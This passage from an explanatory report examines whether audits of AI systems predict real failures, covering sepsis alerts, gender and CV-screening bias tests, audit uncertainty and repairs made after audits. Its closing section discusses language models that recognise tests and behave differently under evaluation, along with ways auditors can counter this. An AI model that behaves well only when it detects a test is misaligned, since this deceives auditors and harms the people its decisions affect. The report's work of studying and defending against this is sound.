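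The Tufts results depended heavily on how scores were counted. Researchers usually take the highest score in a patient's stay, or the highest in the last hours before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis tend to go home quickly (after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis), so they have little time to get a high score by mistake. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

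Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Wong and colleagues counted every score and found higher AUROCs, of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period, but they tested locally tuned versions of the model. Epic's 0.86 can therefore accurately predict what researchers will measure but still be a poor guide to how well the alerts will work for nurses.

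### Artificial and realistic bias tests

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, similarly compared artificial tests of gender bias with realistic tasks. In the artificial tests, a model had to complete a fragment such as "accountant is", or work out whether "he" meant the physician or the secretary in a short sentence. In the realistic tasks, it had to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English.

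The researchers used the same three measures for both kinds of test. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, skew is the average lean towards men, and the stereotype measure is the tendency to match each occupation's usual sex. Suppose a model makes 90% of nurses women and 90% of engineers men. Its neutrality score is 0.8, which is far from even, but its skew is zero because the two gaps cancel out.

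One study compared artificial bias tests with tests based on realistic tasks. Of the three sizes of Llama 2 it covered, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while picking a size at random would be right in about three. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so even a bias test based on plausible use may not predict bias in a different use. The study covered only seven models, all now old, and did not measure harm to anyone.

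Studies of CV screening have found the same sensitivity to context. Researchers commonly test for bias by changing only the names on otherwise identical CVs. In earlier tests, simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to remove the bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated this with leading models of the time and found very little bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name, text about its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, even with the instructions against bias. The models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

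The direction is surprising because Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that language models mostly favoured CVs with white-associated and male names. Both results may be right, since their models ranked CVs by similarity to a job description, whereas Karvonen and Marks asked chatbots for a yes or no. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also reports effects that varied with the model and the job. DeepSeek had a significant gender effect for human resources jobs in one mode and a significant race effect for fraud jobs in another. With so many combinations, some effects will look significant by chance, but auditors still can't assume that a result for one tool or job holds for another, so they should test the hiring tool with the employer's actual instructions and job descriptions.

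A forecast also needs a measure of uncertainty. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that 75% of results had no estimate of variability. Suppose an auditor expects an impact ratio of 0.85 next year. If the ratio typically varies by 0.05 (one standard deviation of a bell curve), the chance that it falls below 0.8 is about 16%. If it varies by 0.10, the chance is about 31%. An employer who sees only the 0.85 can't tell which risk applies. Auditors can't estimate this variation from New York's published audits, because many lack data on race or sex and few were followed by a comparable audit.

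### Attacks and leaks

Security and privacy failures are harder even to count. Some documented attacks, such as those on ID.me and Gmail's spam filter, came through routes that a security audit covers. But an audit can still miss an attack on a route it covers if the attack is cruder than anything the testers tried, as the evasions of the phishing-page detector were.

Known incidents are also a biased sample, because a company will usually notice a large fraud but may never notice a membership inference attack. Researchers found the faults in privacy libraries by testing the code, and it isn't known whether anyone had exploited them.

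*When Errors Become Narratives* describes for one system whether the audit could have caught an incident and, if not, why not. Researchers could learn more by asking the same about every known incident. The answers would measure coverage, the share of known incidents that audits could have caught. To measure predictive validity, researchers would also need audit scores for similar systems without incidents, so they could check whether the systems with incidents had scored worse.

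### Failures that audits prevent

Defenders of audits can reply that a good audit may seem to predict badly because vendors act on it. If they repair every fault it finds, the failures it predicted never happen. Suppose auditors test 200 hiring tools and 50 fail the audit. Without repairs, 20 of those 50 (40%) would later cause serious harm, as would 15 of the 150 that passed (10%), so the audit is a good predictor. If the vendors repair all 50 tools and bring their rate down to 10%, only five of them cause harm. The two groups then have the same rate, and the audit appears to have no predictive value, although it has prevented 15 failures.

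Repairs made after an audit are a serious problem for any analysis that compares only audit scores and later failures. They don't explain the weak results for artificial tests of robustness and bias, because in those studies the same models took both tests without repairs in between.

A study that keeps the unrepaired version can test separately whether the audit predicted failures and whether the repair prevented them. The vendor releases the repaired tool and runs the old one silently on the same cases. If the old version performs as badly as the audit predicted, the prediction was correct, and the difference between the versions measures the repair's effect. Wong and colleagues used a similar arrangement to compare the sepsis models. After hospitals switched to the second version, the first kept producing scores that staff did not see. At Tufts, the second version ran silently, so its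 alerts could not change patients' treatment.

Researchers could measure the whole effect of auditing, including how people respond to the tools, by choosing at random which tools get an extra audit before release and counting the failures in both groups. In the example, 10% of the audited tools and 17.5% of the others would fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 330 tools in each group, or 660 in all. That is most of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, so only a regulator or a very large buyer could run it. Whoever ran it would also have to agree on what counts as a failure before it began.

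### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This would make an audit a worse predictor of failures in use, even if the test cases were otherwise realistic. Suppose a model discriminates in 10% of real cases but never when it detects a test. If it detects 60% of the test cases, the auditor will measure a rate of 4%.

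It is unclear how much models' ability to recognise tests matters for high-risk systems today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between results before deployment and performance in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. But it also gives explanations for the gap that don't depend on models recognising tests, such as multiple-choice questions that can be answered through shortcuts. The results of Karvonen and Marks are just as ambiguous. Their models may have treated the bare CVs as a test, or the added details may have changed the criteria the models used to assess candidates.

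Older kinds of model, such as Smart Check and the sepsis model, calculate a score from a fixed list of features, so they are unlikely to behave differently in a test unless a dishonest developer programs them to detect test data. To make an audit harder for a language model to recognise, the auditor can use real past CVs in their original format, with the same instructions as in live use, and mix them with current applications. Reading the model's explanations is a poor substitute, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, and a model that recognises a test may not mention it either. A better check is to compare the selection rates in the audit with those in a silent trial on similar applicants. If the gap between groups is much larger in the trial, the employer should rely on the trial result, whether or not anyone can establish that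 the model recognised the audit.
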